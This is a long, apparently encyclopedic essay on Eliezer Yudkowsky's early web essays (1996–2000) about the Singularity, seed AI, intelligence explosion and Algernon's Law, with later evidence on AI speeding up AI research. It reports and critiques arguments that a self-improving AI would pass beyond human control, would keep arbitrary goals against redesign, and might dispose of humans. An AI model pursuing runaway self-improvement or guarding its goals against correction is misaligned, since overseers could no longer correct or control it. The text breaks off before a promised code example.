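# The Low Beyond: Eliezer Yudkowsky's early web essays on the Singularity, 1996 to 2000

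## What The Low Beyond was and what survives of it

The Low Beyond was the personal website where Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), published a series of long essays between 1996 and 2000. In them he argued that people should hurry to create minds greater than their own. He later took nearly the opposite position, becoming one of the best-known people warning that superhuman AI could kill everyone. The *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, an early introduction to the subject, sent newcomers to the site for "more details than you can shake a stick at".

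Its two best-known pages became public late on 18 November 1996. Yudkowsky was 17; doc.surf's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives his date of birth as 11 September 1979. Yudkowsky (1996) announced the pages in *Sites*, a short message to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, and said he thought they would interest "all humans on the planet Earth". The first, "Staring into the Singularity", was meant to show how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and how futile it was to discuss life after their arrival. It included an "Interim Meaning of Life", which he summed up as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The second, "Algernon's Law", was a practical guide to raising human intelligence with the technology of the day. It was named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically enhanced intelligence does not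 last.

Both pages drew on ideas that the list's subscribers shared and few other people had come across, so neither was for beginners.

### Singularity, Powers and the name of the site

The word "Singularity" came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His point was partly about forecasting. Forecasters can extend a trend in engine power or computer speed and guess what people will do with the result, but they have no such guide to the decisions of minds smarter than their own.

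By the end of the decade, "Singularity" had acquired new meanings. In March 2000 the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* printed a letter in which Yudkowsky objected to one of its writers using the word for the accelerating pace of change. According to the letter, which Yudkowsky (2001) reposted in *Re: What is the singularity?*, Vinge took the image from the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics break down. Other people then tried to calculate a date, and later the term was applied to any graph that shoots up to infinity, including one of world population that does so in 2029 and has nothing to do with intelligence. Yudkowsky wanted to keep the older meaning, which was the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting breakdown of prediction.

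He was not always so strict himself. In the same letter he admitted to having speculated, "half-seriously", that the growth of intelligence goes to infinity. *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), which he wrote for activists, kept the old definition but added a more practical target of at least one "transhuman", a being somewhat beyond the human level, with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step.

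The essays place superintelligences above transhumans. A superintelligence is a mind far beyond the best human minds in general, not just at one task such as chess. The Powers rank higher still, so far above humanity that it cannot follow their thoughts at all. Yudkowsky did not expect minds to stay at the lower levels for long. Five days before he announced his pages, another subscriber asked why there should be no intermediate minds, such as brains the size of Jupiter. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Zones of Thought*, answered that a smarter being is better at inventing still smarter beings, so he saw no reason for the process to stop halfway.

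The term "Power" comes from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), in which a thing's location in the galaxy limits how intelligent it can be. Thought is impossible in the Unthinking Depths, at the galaxy's centre. The Slow Zone, which contains Earth, surrounds them, followed by the Beyond and then the Transcend, where the Powers live. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called these zones an ad hoc device for putting mortals and Powers in the same story, and he did not believe in them as physics.

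The Low Beyond is the lower part of Vinge's Beyond, just above the Slow Zone, and the site almost certainly took its name from there. There is a good deal of circumstantial evidence for this. The site's home page file was named "beyond", and the November 1996 argument about Powers took place in a thread titled "Zones of Thought". In *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* (1999), Yudkowsky complained about the limits of ordinary programming and compared overcomplicated software to "something out of the Slow Zone" without explaining the phrase. One of his first critics on the list, Damien Sullivan, posted as "Twirlip of Greymist", a play on the name of one of the novel's characters. If the name does come from the novel, it fits an author who was writing about Powers without claiming to be one, since the Low Beyond is only just above the region where humanity lives.

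### Seed AI and nanotechnology

The essays describe two ways to produce a mind greater than a human one. "Algernon's Law" is about the first, altering people through what Yudkowsky called neurohacking, the use of surgery and drugs to strengthen particular mental abilities while weakening others. An "Algernon" is a person with such an enhancement. From 1998 the site's main subject was the second way, a "seed AI". *The Plan to Singularity* defines this as an AI that starts out "dumber than human" but can redesign itself to become more intelligent. It can then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, so the programmers have to write only the first version.

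Molecular nanotechnology appears in both periods. In the 1980s, the engineer K. Eric Drexler had described it as molecule-sized machines that would assemble objects, including copies of themselves, atom by atom. Many transhumanists expected it within decades. In his letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, Yudkowsky mocked a projection that materials science would reach the level of single atoms in 2040, a date he considered far too late.

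Such machines mattered to Yudkowsky mostly because they were fast. A mind inside a computer can design a better computer, but ordinary factories take months or years to build it. With nanotechnology, the mind could have its new hardware almost at once. The most extreme version of this claim is in *Interim purpose* (Yudkowsky, 1996), an exchange of letters with a reader, Tim Freeman, that Yudkowsky forwarded to the list. He thought it "entirely possible" that the Singularity would come precisely 14 hours after he, or the right Algernons, walked into a nanotechnology laboratory. In the same letters, Freeman worried that people revived from cryonic freezing might wake in a world so advanced that they could only be pets. Yudkowsky offered in answer a "Moravec Transfer", the roboticist Hans Moravec's idea of moving a mind from a brain into a computer piece by piece.

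Nanotechnology was frightening because machines that can rebuild matter quickly can also destroy things quickly. By the time of *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky regarded it as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, so he wanted a seed AI to exist before nanotechnological weapons did.

### The Extropians list

The Extropians were transhumanists who wanted to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. They coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy. *The Extropian Creed*, a critical essay on the website of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quotes their definition of the word, which includes the values of "those who want to overcome human limits through technology". Their politics were largely libertarian. Prominent members included the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Drexler, so a teenager who posted to the list could expect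 answers from people who had thought about his subject for years.

The list's archive is now the main source on how the essays first appeared, but its start is missing. In June 1999 Harvey Newstrom, a longer-standing subscriber, explained that the list had once been open only to paying members, who could not copy its messages to anyone else, and that nobody had archived its early days. Yudkowsky (1999), who had supposed until then that the list began in 1996, reacted to the loss in *Re: Nextropians* as if a great library had burned. The gap does not affect the record of his own pages, since the surviving archive has both the announcement of November 1996 and the first replies to it.

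### The main pages

For almost two years after the announcement, "Staring into the Singularity" and "Algernon's Law" were the site's main attractions. The next large additions came on the evening of 7 September 1998. They grew out of an online colloquium on Vinge's idea, in which Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, had doubted that human-level AI would quickly lead to AI far above that level. Yudkowsky tried to list every principle that would affect the answer, then decided the list needed its own page. Yudkowsky (1998) announced the result in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* as a "fairly massive tome" of 210 kilobytes, about half finished. One joking alternative title was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". An hour later, in *SITE: Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) announced a page of about 65 kilobytes with a few conclusions drawn from the larger one,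 for readers willing to trust its summaries.

Two pages for wider use followed. The "Frequently Asked Questions about the Meaning of Life", usually shortened to the Meaning of Life FAQ, was for people with no technical background. *The Plan to Singularity* was for people ready to work or give money. Yudkowsky opened it to the public on 1 January 2000 with the greeting "Welcome to the millennium" (Yudkowsky, 2000, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*). Its single-file version was 403 kilobytes, roughly the length of a book.

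| Page | Dates | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| "Staring into the Singularity" | November 1996; version 1.2.5, May 2001 | Why minds above the human level are incomprehensible, and why people should create them soon |
| "Algernon's Law" | November 1996; version 1.1, February 1999 | How to strengthen human mental abilities, and why evolution has attached a price |
| "Coding a Transhuman AI" | September 1998; version 2.0a, May 2000 | Design notes for a seed AI |
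| "Singularity Analysis" | September 1998 | Guesses about how an AI would pass the human level and what superintelligences would want |
| Meaning of Life FAQ | 1999; updated 2000 | The purpose of life, for general readers |
| *The Plan to Singularity* | 1999 to 2000; version 1.0.10, April 2001 | A programme for completing a seed AI by 2010 |

### Addresses and copies

The site moved several times. In November 1996 it was in Yudkowsky's personal directory, "~eliezer", on tezcat.com. By September 1998 he was giving out addresses at pobox.com, and in June 1999 he told a puzzled reader that the pobox address was the "correct" one, although it only forwarded visitors to singularity.posthuman.com. The forwarding address let him change hosts without breaking every link, and he was still using it for the home page in January 2000. In *Re: The Quest for the Purpose of Life*, Yudkowsky (2002) directed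 a correspondent to a copy of the Meaning of Life FAQ at sysopmind.com. The FAQ later moved to yudkowsky.net, where he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

Several of the essays also survive on other people's sites. The notice at the head of "Singularity Analysis" lets anyone copy or mirror the page if they omit nothing, mark any changes and link to the original. Mirrors of old text-file collections hold that page and *The Plan to Singularity*, and the independent researcher Gwern Branwen's site has "Algernon's Law". Yudkowsky revised constantly, so each copy preserves only the version that the copier found.

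### Which version is which

The copy of Yudkowsky's essay that people usually link to is *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001), dated 27 May 2001. The programmer George Hotz, for example, included it in a list of five links that had shaped his thinking. By then Yudkowsky was 21 and a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that had formed around his plans in July 2000. Readers therefore can't assume that this text matches what he wrote at 17.

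The best evidence for the earlier wording comes from readers who answered it within days. On 29 November 1996, Sullivan (1996), in *PHIL: Counter-Yudkowsky*, quoted the lines "The Powers are beyond our ability to comprehend. Get the picture?" and attacked the essay's idea of "Perceptual Transcends", jumps in intelligence after which hard truths become obvious at a glance, so both were in the first version. The instruction to reach the Singularity as soon as possible was also there, since Freeman disputed it on 21 November. Freeman agreed with Yudkowsky's criticism of a futuristic story about a man whose hand is repaired after a car runs over it, noting that the story's other technology would make cars, hands and biological people obsolete.

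At least one number in the essay seems to have changed, the year when computers will match the raw processing power of the human brain. The essay's opening calculates it as 2021 in the text that the blogger Papworth (2005) quoted in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. In 1996, however, Freeman saw a good chance that the Singularity would not happen by 2035, and Yudkowsky replied that if it had not happened by then it was not going to happen at all. The letter of March 2000 also describes 2035 as the most famous result of the same calculation, and as obsolete. Most likely, the 1996 page said 2035 and Yudkowsky later changed it to 2021. Freeman could have taken 2035 from somewhere else, but 2021 is probably a revised figure rather than the forecast Yudkowsky made at 17.

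The 1996 announcement stated the central claim of "Algernon's Law" as "Any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage." Version 1.1, which Yudkowsky (1996) published as *Algernon's Law* and updated on 26 February 1999, restricts the claim to any "simple major enhancement to human intelligence". This allows for small improvements that have no drawbacks. The first wording rules them out, which is hard to reconcile with the page's remark that evolution may still be slowly raising the average IQ. The 1996 wording may only be a hasty summary for an email, so the page could have been more careful from the start. Other parts of version 1.1 are certainly later additions, because it refers to "Coding a Transhuman AI", which did not exist until 1998, and answers readers who had written in with exceptions to the law.

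The remaining pages need similar care. In 2002 a robotics blog reposted the opening of the *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), but it used the updated text, since it gives figures for computing power "as of 2000". "Singularity Analysis" relies throughout on the 1998 version of "Coding a Transhuman AI". In May 2000, in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky (2000) replaced that version with a new one, which he introduced with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." The surviving *Plan to Singularity* opens with a note, added after the Singularity Institute was founded, saying that much of the plan is out of date.

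The most misleading date is on *The Singularitarian Principles* (1999), a companion page to the *Plan* that sets out what supporters of the Singularity had in common. The page is dated 1 January 2000 at the top, with a revision date of 19 April 2001 a few lines below. In it Yudkowsky recalls once being sure that superintelligent meant "super-ethical", and adds that the invention of Friendly AI, his name for AI deliberately designed to be benevolent, has made things more complicated. A reader who goes by the first date could place that change of mind more than a year too early.

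## How the essays argued that intelligence would grow explosively

"Staring into the Singularity" opens with an argument about computer speed, which engineers had been doubling about every two years. Yudkowsky asked what would happen once the engineers were AIs running on the machines they were improving.

In the wording that Papworth copied in 2005, he restates the rule twice. Speed doubles every two years, then every two years "of work", and finally every two "subjective" years of work, meaning years as the worker experiences them. An AI on a computer of double speed gets through two subjective years in one calendar year. So if AIs start out level with humans, their first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months. Yudkowsky continued the list to a month and a half and then wrote "Singularity". The intervals add up to a finite time:

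2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

An unlimited number of doublings would fit into those four years.

### What the doubling argument assumes

The total is four years only if every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling instead needs r times as much work as the one before, each interval is r/2 times the previous one, because the AIs work twice as fast after each doubling. The total is then 4/(2 − r) years, as long as r is below 2.

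| Assumption | First four intervals, in years | Total time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Equal work each time (r = 1) | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| Half as much work again each time (r = 1.5) | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 8 years |
| Twice the work each time (r = 2) | 2, 2, 2, 2 | No limit |
| Equal work, plus a fixed three-month delay | 2.25, 1.25, 0.75, 0.5 | No limit |

At r = 2 the AIs only keep up the old pace, and above 2 progress slows. Yudkowsky's opening assumes without argument that r is 1. The steady doublings of the past don't establish the value of r, because the number of engineers and the quality of their tools were growing over the same decades. Engineers also tend to make the easy improvements first, which is a reason to expect r to be above 1.

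George Hotz, the programmer who had listed Yudkowsky's essay among his influences in July 2023, is troubled by the case in the last row of the table. Writing as geohot (2026) in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, he recalled reading Yudkowsky and believing that runaway self-improvement was coming. Then he started a company that makes hardware about as complicated as a mobile phone. Suppliers sent the wrong part, chips warped in the oven, and cheap freight from China took three weeks by boat. He wrote that a chip takes three months to make and that "humans are barely in the loop", so faster thinking would do little to shorten the wait.

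Hotz is right that a delay of this kind removes the finite end date, but growth could still be very fast. With three months of manufacturing per step and r = 1, ten doublings would take about six and a half years instead of the usual twenty, and speed would eventually grow sixteenfold every year. Yudkowsky's way around the delay was molecular nanotechnology. Hotz doubts that any such shortcut exists. He mentions a novel in which an AI takes off by discovering a quantum trick for manipulating matter, and says that in reality there is no trick.

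### The date of 2021 and the evidence of 2026

Yudkowsky calculated that the countdown would start in 2021, based on the computing speeds of the day, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power. "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner," he added. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he aimed for 2010 and thought 2005 would be better.

The 2021 date refers to hardware, and whether it was right depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power one accepts. But the countdown depends on AIs of human ability, and 2021 was too early for those. No AI could take over the work of computer engineers that year, and the Singularity did not arrive in 2025, when a four-year countdown from 2021 would have ended. Yudkowsky later wrote that his kind of Singularity "has little to do with Moore's Law", the trend of steady doublings in computing.

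People have since tried to measure the loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. The most direct attempt is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, summarise METR's estimate that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. Perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, which implies that AI alone sped up progress about 1.7 times. Lifland and colleagues, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving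 before 2029.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings. Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them also vary. In July 2026, METR (2026) cited self-reported productivity gains of around four times in one source and two times in another, and noted that both sources included strong cautions.

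The second line of evidence is the pretraining loss of 13 models, published by OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

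Something other than AI may have caused the bend in the curve. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offered a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, so when it fixed the problem, two years of human research and a backlog of computing power took effect together. Loss is also a partial measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that it leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

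The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a similar doubt about Anthropic in November 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. If the second jump came from AI doing research, one might expect it to come on top of the first, making the leading models improve four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may have made the same discovery later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits this reading. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures of ability and attributed the change to reasoning models.

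METR's estimate is still good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, which was speculation in 1996. But the doubling argument also depends on r, which measures how much harder each improvement is than the last. Estimating r would take several doublings in the pace of research, not just one, and a record of the work each needed.

### Minds that differ in kind

Speed alone would produce people who think like us, only faster, but Yudkowsky wanted to show that the Powers would be different in kind. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, a message to the Extropians list on 3 December 1996, he quoted definitions from "Staring" that defined smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. Many people, for example, can follow a mathematical proof that they could never have found. He compared this gap to the one computer scientists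 draw between P, the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, those whose answers it can check quickly.

The four abilities rest on "semantic primitives", the basic units that a mind takes in without effort. The mind builds its ideas by combining these primitives into larger structures. In a Perceptual Transcend, the structures of one generation become the primitives of the next. Whatever the old mind could comprehend with effort becomes obvious in retrospect, and whatever it could invent becomes simply obvious. A mind one such step above humanity would perceive all human knowledge "in a single flash of experience", as we now perceive a whole picture.

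Yudkowsky thought this would be fairly easy to engineer, given enough computing power to make the structures automatic. The new mind could combine its new primitives in the old ways and have thoughts that no human could. He was less sure that it would invent new kinds of thought, and he admitted that in the worst case all progress would be automatic and nobody would be consciously creative any more. He said he had come up with the idea in about thirty seconds and expected the Powers to find something better.

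Yudkowsky was answering Damien Sullivan, who suspected that intelligence levels off. Sullivan compared levels of intelligence to the programming languages in Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where BlooP is limited, FlooP is stronger and can carry out any computation, and the imaginary GlooP is stronger still. He wrote that humans may already be at FlooP's level, in which case there is no higher level of the kind Yudkowsky imagined. He argued that a trend can't simply be extended upwards, because "it could plateau at some universal point". Sullivan accepted that Powers might be vastly better at inventing things, but he doubted that they could think anything that people could not understand afterwards, given enough time.

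Yudkowsky had said that human brains could simulate a Power's thoughts only over billions of years. On 9 December Sullivan took this as a concession, arguing that a dog's brain could run for a billion years without reaching human thought. If people could simulate a Power at all, Sullivan reasoned, the gap between people and Powers was smaller than the gap between dogs and people, and different in kind.

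In "Singularity Analysis", two years later, Yudkowsky called Sullivan's position "flat wrong". He imagined a program that needs at least a quintillion (10¹⁸) internal states. A person with unlimited paper and time could work through it step by step but could never understand it as a whole, because a brain has only about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its cells. A dog might likewise learn to manipulate a computer's symbols without understanding them.

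This is a good reply if understanding means that one person can hold an idea in mind, but Sullivan was defending something slightly different. It also leaves open whether superintelligent thought would be of this kind. Yudkowsky found quintillion-state information questionable and relied more on the possibility that a Power could write short programs too dense for people to follow.

Another subscriber objected that "smartness" was a cluster of distinct skills. Yudkowsky agreed that people's strengths differ, and gave the example of someone who is good at tracing single causes but bad at tracing long chains of them. He was describing himself. "Algernon's Law" was his theory of why such strengths and weaknesses go together.

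### Algernon's Law

The law is that any simple major enhancement of human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. According to Yudkowsky, the human brain grew rapidly in the recent evolutionary past, and its newer mechanisms have not had time to become too entangled for evolution to change. If one simple mutation could greatly raise intelligence without drawbacks, it would probably have appeared and spread already. Since people don't have it, any such change must have drawbacks that would have outweighed its benefits for our ancestors.

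He compared it to Murphy's Law, a rule of thumb that engineers need to know even though it has exceptions. It "can't be outwitted by accident", he wrote, but he thought people could get around it deliberately, for these reasons:

- A price that mattered to evolution may not matter now. Extra brain cells need extra food, for example, which is a small problem for people with plenty to eat.
- People have goals other than reproduction. They may be glad to lose an instinct that helped their ancestors have children.
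- Designers can combine several changes that are harmful separately and useful together. Evolution would need an immense time to assemble such a package.
- A person can accept being worse at most things in exchange for being extraordinarily good at one, and other people can cover the weaknesses.

The last of these was the basis of his main proposal. He divided the mind into "modules", groups of brain cells that each handle one kind of thinking, and called a person with one greatly enlarged module a Specialist. He proposed to reach the modules through emotions, which often have a known location, because modules for reasoning are spread across the brain and hard to target. His "Key Hypothesis" was that "specific emotions have evolved to invoke specific cognitive abilities". He tentatively matched despair with analysing causes, frustration with inventive design, enthusiasm with short-term planning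 and the joy of success with forming new concepts. A brain implant that continuously stimulated one emotion would keep its module busy, and the module would gradually take over resources from its neighbours.

Because young brains adapt most, the proposal extended to children. Yudkowsky wanted tests on chimpanzees first, and he asked for informed consent from the children themselves, not their parents. He didn't explain how a child could give informed consent to experimental brain surgery expected to damage some of their abilities.

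Nearly everything in this plan is conjecture. Yudkowsky cited no experiment in which stimulating an emotion had strengthened an ability, and he admitted that there was basically no way to predict the side effects. His evidence was mostly his own case. He believed he was a natural Specialist in despair, with a gift for causes and design and a weakness in planning. At eleven he had scored 1410 out of 1600 on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and at about twelve he had lost nearly all his mental energy. He reasoned that two such rare things in one person probably had one cause in the brain.

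Yudkowsky acknowledged some of the problems. After writing the first version, he realised that he had skipped a school year, which made his original test statistics "totally worthless". He had also described most of his other symptoms only after he had the theory. He still put the odds against his level of ability at about five million to one.

The outside evidence was weaker. In one study he had come across, people trying to solve impossible anagrams showed more activity in two brain regions that he connected with frustration, and less in the hippocampus, which helps form memories. This is consistent with his account of himself, but it doesn't show that an implant could produce a Specialist. The evolutionary argument is much stronger than the surgical plan and doesn't depend on it.

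In 1996 Yudkowsky expected enhanced humans to bring about the Singularity. By the time he wrote *The Plan to Singularity*, he considered AI easier to develop than enhanced humans, and his account of runaway growth had shifted to software.

### Power, efficiency and intelligence

Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* dates the colloquium's open debate on the Extropians list to 6–20 September 1998, so the debate was still under way when Yudkowsky posted "Singularity Analysis".

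In Yudkowsky's model, an AI's intelligence is determined by its power, meaning the computing hardware available to it, and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence its program gets out of that hardware. A more intelligent AI is a better programmer, so it can improve its own code. This raises its efficiency and makes it more intelligent, and the loop repeats.

Yudkowsky described this without numbers, but a simple example shows how it works. Suppose each gain in intelligence leads to a further gain g times as large. If g is one half, an initial gain of 1 leads to gains of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the AI's improvement levels off at a total gain of 2. Yudkowsky called this a bottleneck. If g is 1 or more, each gain is at least as large as the last, and the AI keeps improving. The point where that begins is the "Transcend Point".

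In the short run an AI has a fixed amount of hardware, even if that is the entire internet. Once the AI is clever enough to design better circuits or nanotechnology, its computing power begins to grow as well, and Yudkowsky called this stage the "Singularity Point". The first part of the explosion therefore consists of rewriting code, and Hotz's three months in a chip factory would not delay it. Yudkowsky still thought that too little hardware might cause a bottleneck at almost any level, and that a Power might manage to write a runaway program for a Mac Plus, a home computer of the 1980s, but no human could.

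Yudkowsky expected the main bottleneck to be what he called architecture, the overall design of the AI's mind. An AI that doesn't understand its own design can only tune the parts it already has. His precedent was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, whose acknowledged weakness was that it could not program itself to work in new fields. Once an AI understood its architecture, it could give itself new abilities, and he guessed that it would then "go all the way".

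### Max More's objection

Yudkowsky called More's doubt about a quick jump from human-level to vastly superhuman AI the best objection anyone had raised, and then strengthened it. He noted that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might be a coincidence or might mark a bottleneck that every mind runs into. He conceded that his own Algernon's Law supported the bottleneck explanation, since it implied that evolution had got stuck there.

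His main reply was that human brains have never gone through this loop of self-improvement. Genes build a mechanism that wires up the brain, and the resulting intelligence does not go back and redesign the mechanism. The human level is therefore weak evidence of where a mind that rewrites itself would stop. He also argued that evolution stopped enlarging the brain because a larger one would need too much food, and that extra brain cells would make people smarter. He based this last claim on what he had "personally witnessed", and conceded that it was hard to prove.

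He also doubted that an AI could stay at human level for long. It would combine human understanding with a computer's speed and accuracy, as if the chess champion Garry Kasparov had the chess computer Deep Blue built into his head. It might also have a dedicated sense for computer code, as people have for shapes and space. Programming, the skill the loop depends on, would be one of its greatest strengths.

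This reply assumes that the AI has full human understanding as well as its machine advantages. Yudkowsky saw that it might need those advantages to make up for poor understanding, leaving it only as capable as a human overall. If it also had no spare hardware, and its program was no more efficient than its makers could write, it could stay at that level for years. "Max More, as I said, could be right," he wrote. He still expected an AI to get stuck somewhere below the human level and then rise quickly past it, and he gave ten years as the upper limit for a stall at the human level.

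The ten years do not follow from the model. Yudkowsky imagined the stall lasting through two or three doublings of computer power, or about four to six years at the usual pace, so he was allowing some margin. But extra hardware ends a stall only if it makes the AI better at improving itself, and he and More disagreed about whether it would.

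## Why the essays said to hurry, and who objected

An AI that improved itself that quickly would soon be beyond anyone's control, so a great deal would depend on what it wanted. In 1996 Yudkowsky told Tim Freeman, the reader who had written to him about the new pages, that "the Powers will be ethical" and that he was surer of this than of the next sunrise.

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in the 3 December message to the Extropians list that also contains his definition of smartness. The same reasoning led him to the Interim Meaning of Life.

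### A goal that justifies itself

Put in steps, the argument that Yudkowsky made runs as follows:

1. People pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch.
2. Anyone who keeps asking why will arrive at goals that came from evolution or upbringing. Evolution made itching unpleasant, which explains the goal but doesn't justify it.
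3. A mind that questions all its goals will therefore look for one that justifies itself, with no further goal behind it. Yudkowsky called this the Meaning of Life and compared it to a First Cause, which starts a chain of causes without having a cause of its own.
4. Such a goal would not depend on anyone's point of view, so it would hold for every mind.
5. No human has found it, and greater minds would be better at looking.
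6. Until someone finds it, the sensible thing to do is to create those minds.

This is more modest than the slogan about reaching the Singularity as fast as possible. Yudkowsky was proposing how to act without yet knowing what is good, and he thought a Power that had not yet found the answer would reason the same way.

Damien Sullivan asked why the meaning of life should be the same for everyone, and said that to him, the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed him. Yudkowsky replied that even if the answer were a private experience such as pleasure, whatever justified it in one mind would justify it in others. He compared this to consciousness, which is also private but must have an explanation that covers all minds.

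Another critic thought the word "self-justifying" was meaningless, because justification is a relation between two different things. On 5 December Yudkowsky answered that one could say the same about reference, yet some sentences refer to themselves. That is a fair answer to the charge that the idea makes no sense, but it doesn't show that a self-justifying goal exists. The only self-justifying thing he named was the reason anything exists at all, which is not a goal.

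Two months later, in February 1997, Yudkowsky accepted that he had nothing to point to. He wrote that the Powers might have to engineer such a goal instead of discovering it, and that they would first need to explain both why the universe exists and how consciousness works. He put the chance of success between 20% and 70%, "depending on how optimistic I'm feeling that day". This concedes more than he seems to have noticed, because a mind that builds its ultimate goal, unlike one that discovers it, may have to choose among several and would need some other goal to make that choice.

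### Nothing to lose

Yudkowsky also argued that haste was acceptable whether or not life had meaning. If human lives had objective meaning, he reasoned, the Powers would know it. If they had none, then "ethically speaking" he did not care whether the Powers broke people up for spare atoms.

The table illustrates this with invented scores. Holding back always scores 0, and the other column shows how much better or worse hurrying is.

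| Situation | Hurry | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Human lives have objective meaning, and the Powers act on it | +100 | 0 |
| Nothing has objective meaning | 0 | 0 |
| Human lives matter, but nothing makes the Powers care | −100 | 0 |

Yudkowsky's defence leaves out the bottom row. Without that row, hurrying has the higher expected gain however unlikely objective meaning is. At a probability of 1%, the expected gain is 1 point from hurrying and zero from holding back.

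With the bottom row included, hurrying can have a negative score. Suppose there is a 70% chance that nothing matters, a 10% chance that the Powers do what is right and a 20% chance that they don't care. Hurrying then scores 10 − 20 = −10. When the possible gain and loss are equally large, as here, hurrying scores above zero only if the Powers are more likely to do what is right than not to care.

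The zeros assigned to outcomes in a universe without objective meaning are also open to dispute. John K. Clark (1997), in *The Meaning of Life*, told Yudkowsky that ethics are "what we say they are" and are the most important human invention. If he was right, everyone's death would be a terrible loss even in such a universe, and hurrying could do great harm there too.

Yudkowsky himself used a more cautious argument when he considered what Powers should do if life seemed meaningless. In February 1997 he wrote that they could always kill themselves later, but would feel stupid if they did it and it turned out that they shouldn't have. The same argument is a reason to delay creating a Power, because nobody can reverse that either.

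By September 1998 he was much less comfortable about the result. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) said he had got large chunks of "Staring into the Singularity" wrong and had let his wishes determine his philosophy. He was still sure the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that ethical Powers would spare people, since efficiency might require taking them apart. Yet he wrote that his commitment was "fairly unaffected" by whether such probabilities were 0% or 90%, because he judged outcomes by objective value and not by human survival. By that standard, if the best use of our atoms is something other than us, human extinction belongs in the top row of the table. The following January he wrote, "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them".

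"Singularity Analysis", which Yudkowsky announced the same day as *Breaker of Dreams*, has an entry for each of the less cheerful possibilities. Under "Life is meaningless", to which he gave a moderate probability, a superintelligence becomes certain that all goals have zero value and stops. He didn't worry about this because it "cancels out" of any decision about where to put one's effort, as the row of zeros does in the table. Under "Weird motivations", which resembles the table's bottom row, superintelligences end up with arbitrary goals, perhaps ones that humans gave them. He rated this "very slightly plausible" and warned people not to try it.

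### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Yudkowsky rated arbitrary goals so low because he thought they would not last. "Truths are more stable under superintelligence than lies," he wrote in "Singularity Analysis", and he counted moral questions as questions of truth. An AI that redesigns itself many times has many chances to drop a goal that has no justification. If it drops a justified goal, it can work that goal out again, but it has no way to recover an arbitrary one. He gave an 85% chance that justified goals become certain to win at some level of intelligence, and thought they would almost certainly win in any case.

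The AI has to judge each redesign by the goals it has at the time. If it wants something arbitrary, it has a reason to keep that desire, because it can see that a version of itself without the desire would be less likely to bring the thing about. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's assumption that the AI would regard its own unsupported goals as mistakes.

Knowing what is right also doesn't guarantee acting on it. Yudkowsky had seen this in December 1996, when he wrote that whether a Power would be ethical depended on whether the Meaning of Life was able "to override built-in goals". His assurances to Freeman don't include this condition.

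In February 1997 Yudkowsky illustrated the gap with a short piece of code, which he called a "ridiculously simplified" model of emotional goals. Each goal has a value, which represents how much the mind wants it, and a list of the further goals that justify it. Survival has a value of 700 and reproduction 400, with nothing on their lists. Embarrassment is worth −300. Dressing properly gets its value from two of these, because it helps a little with reproduction and prevents embarrassment:

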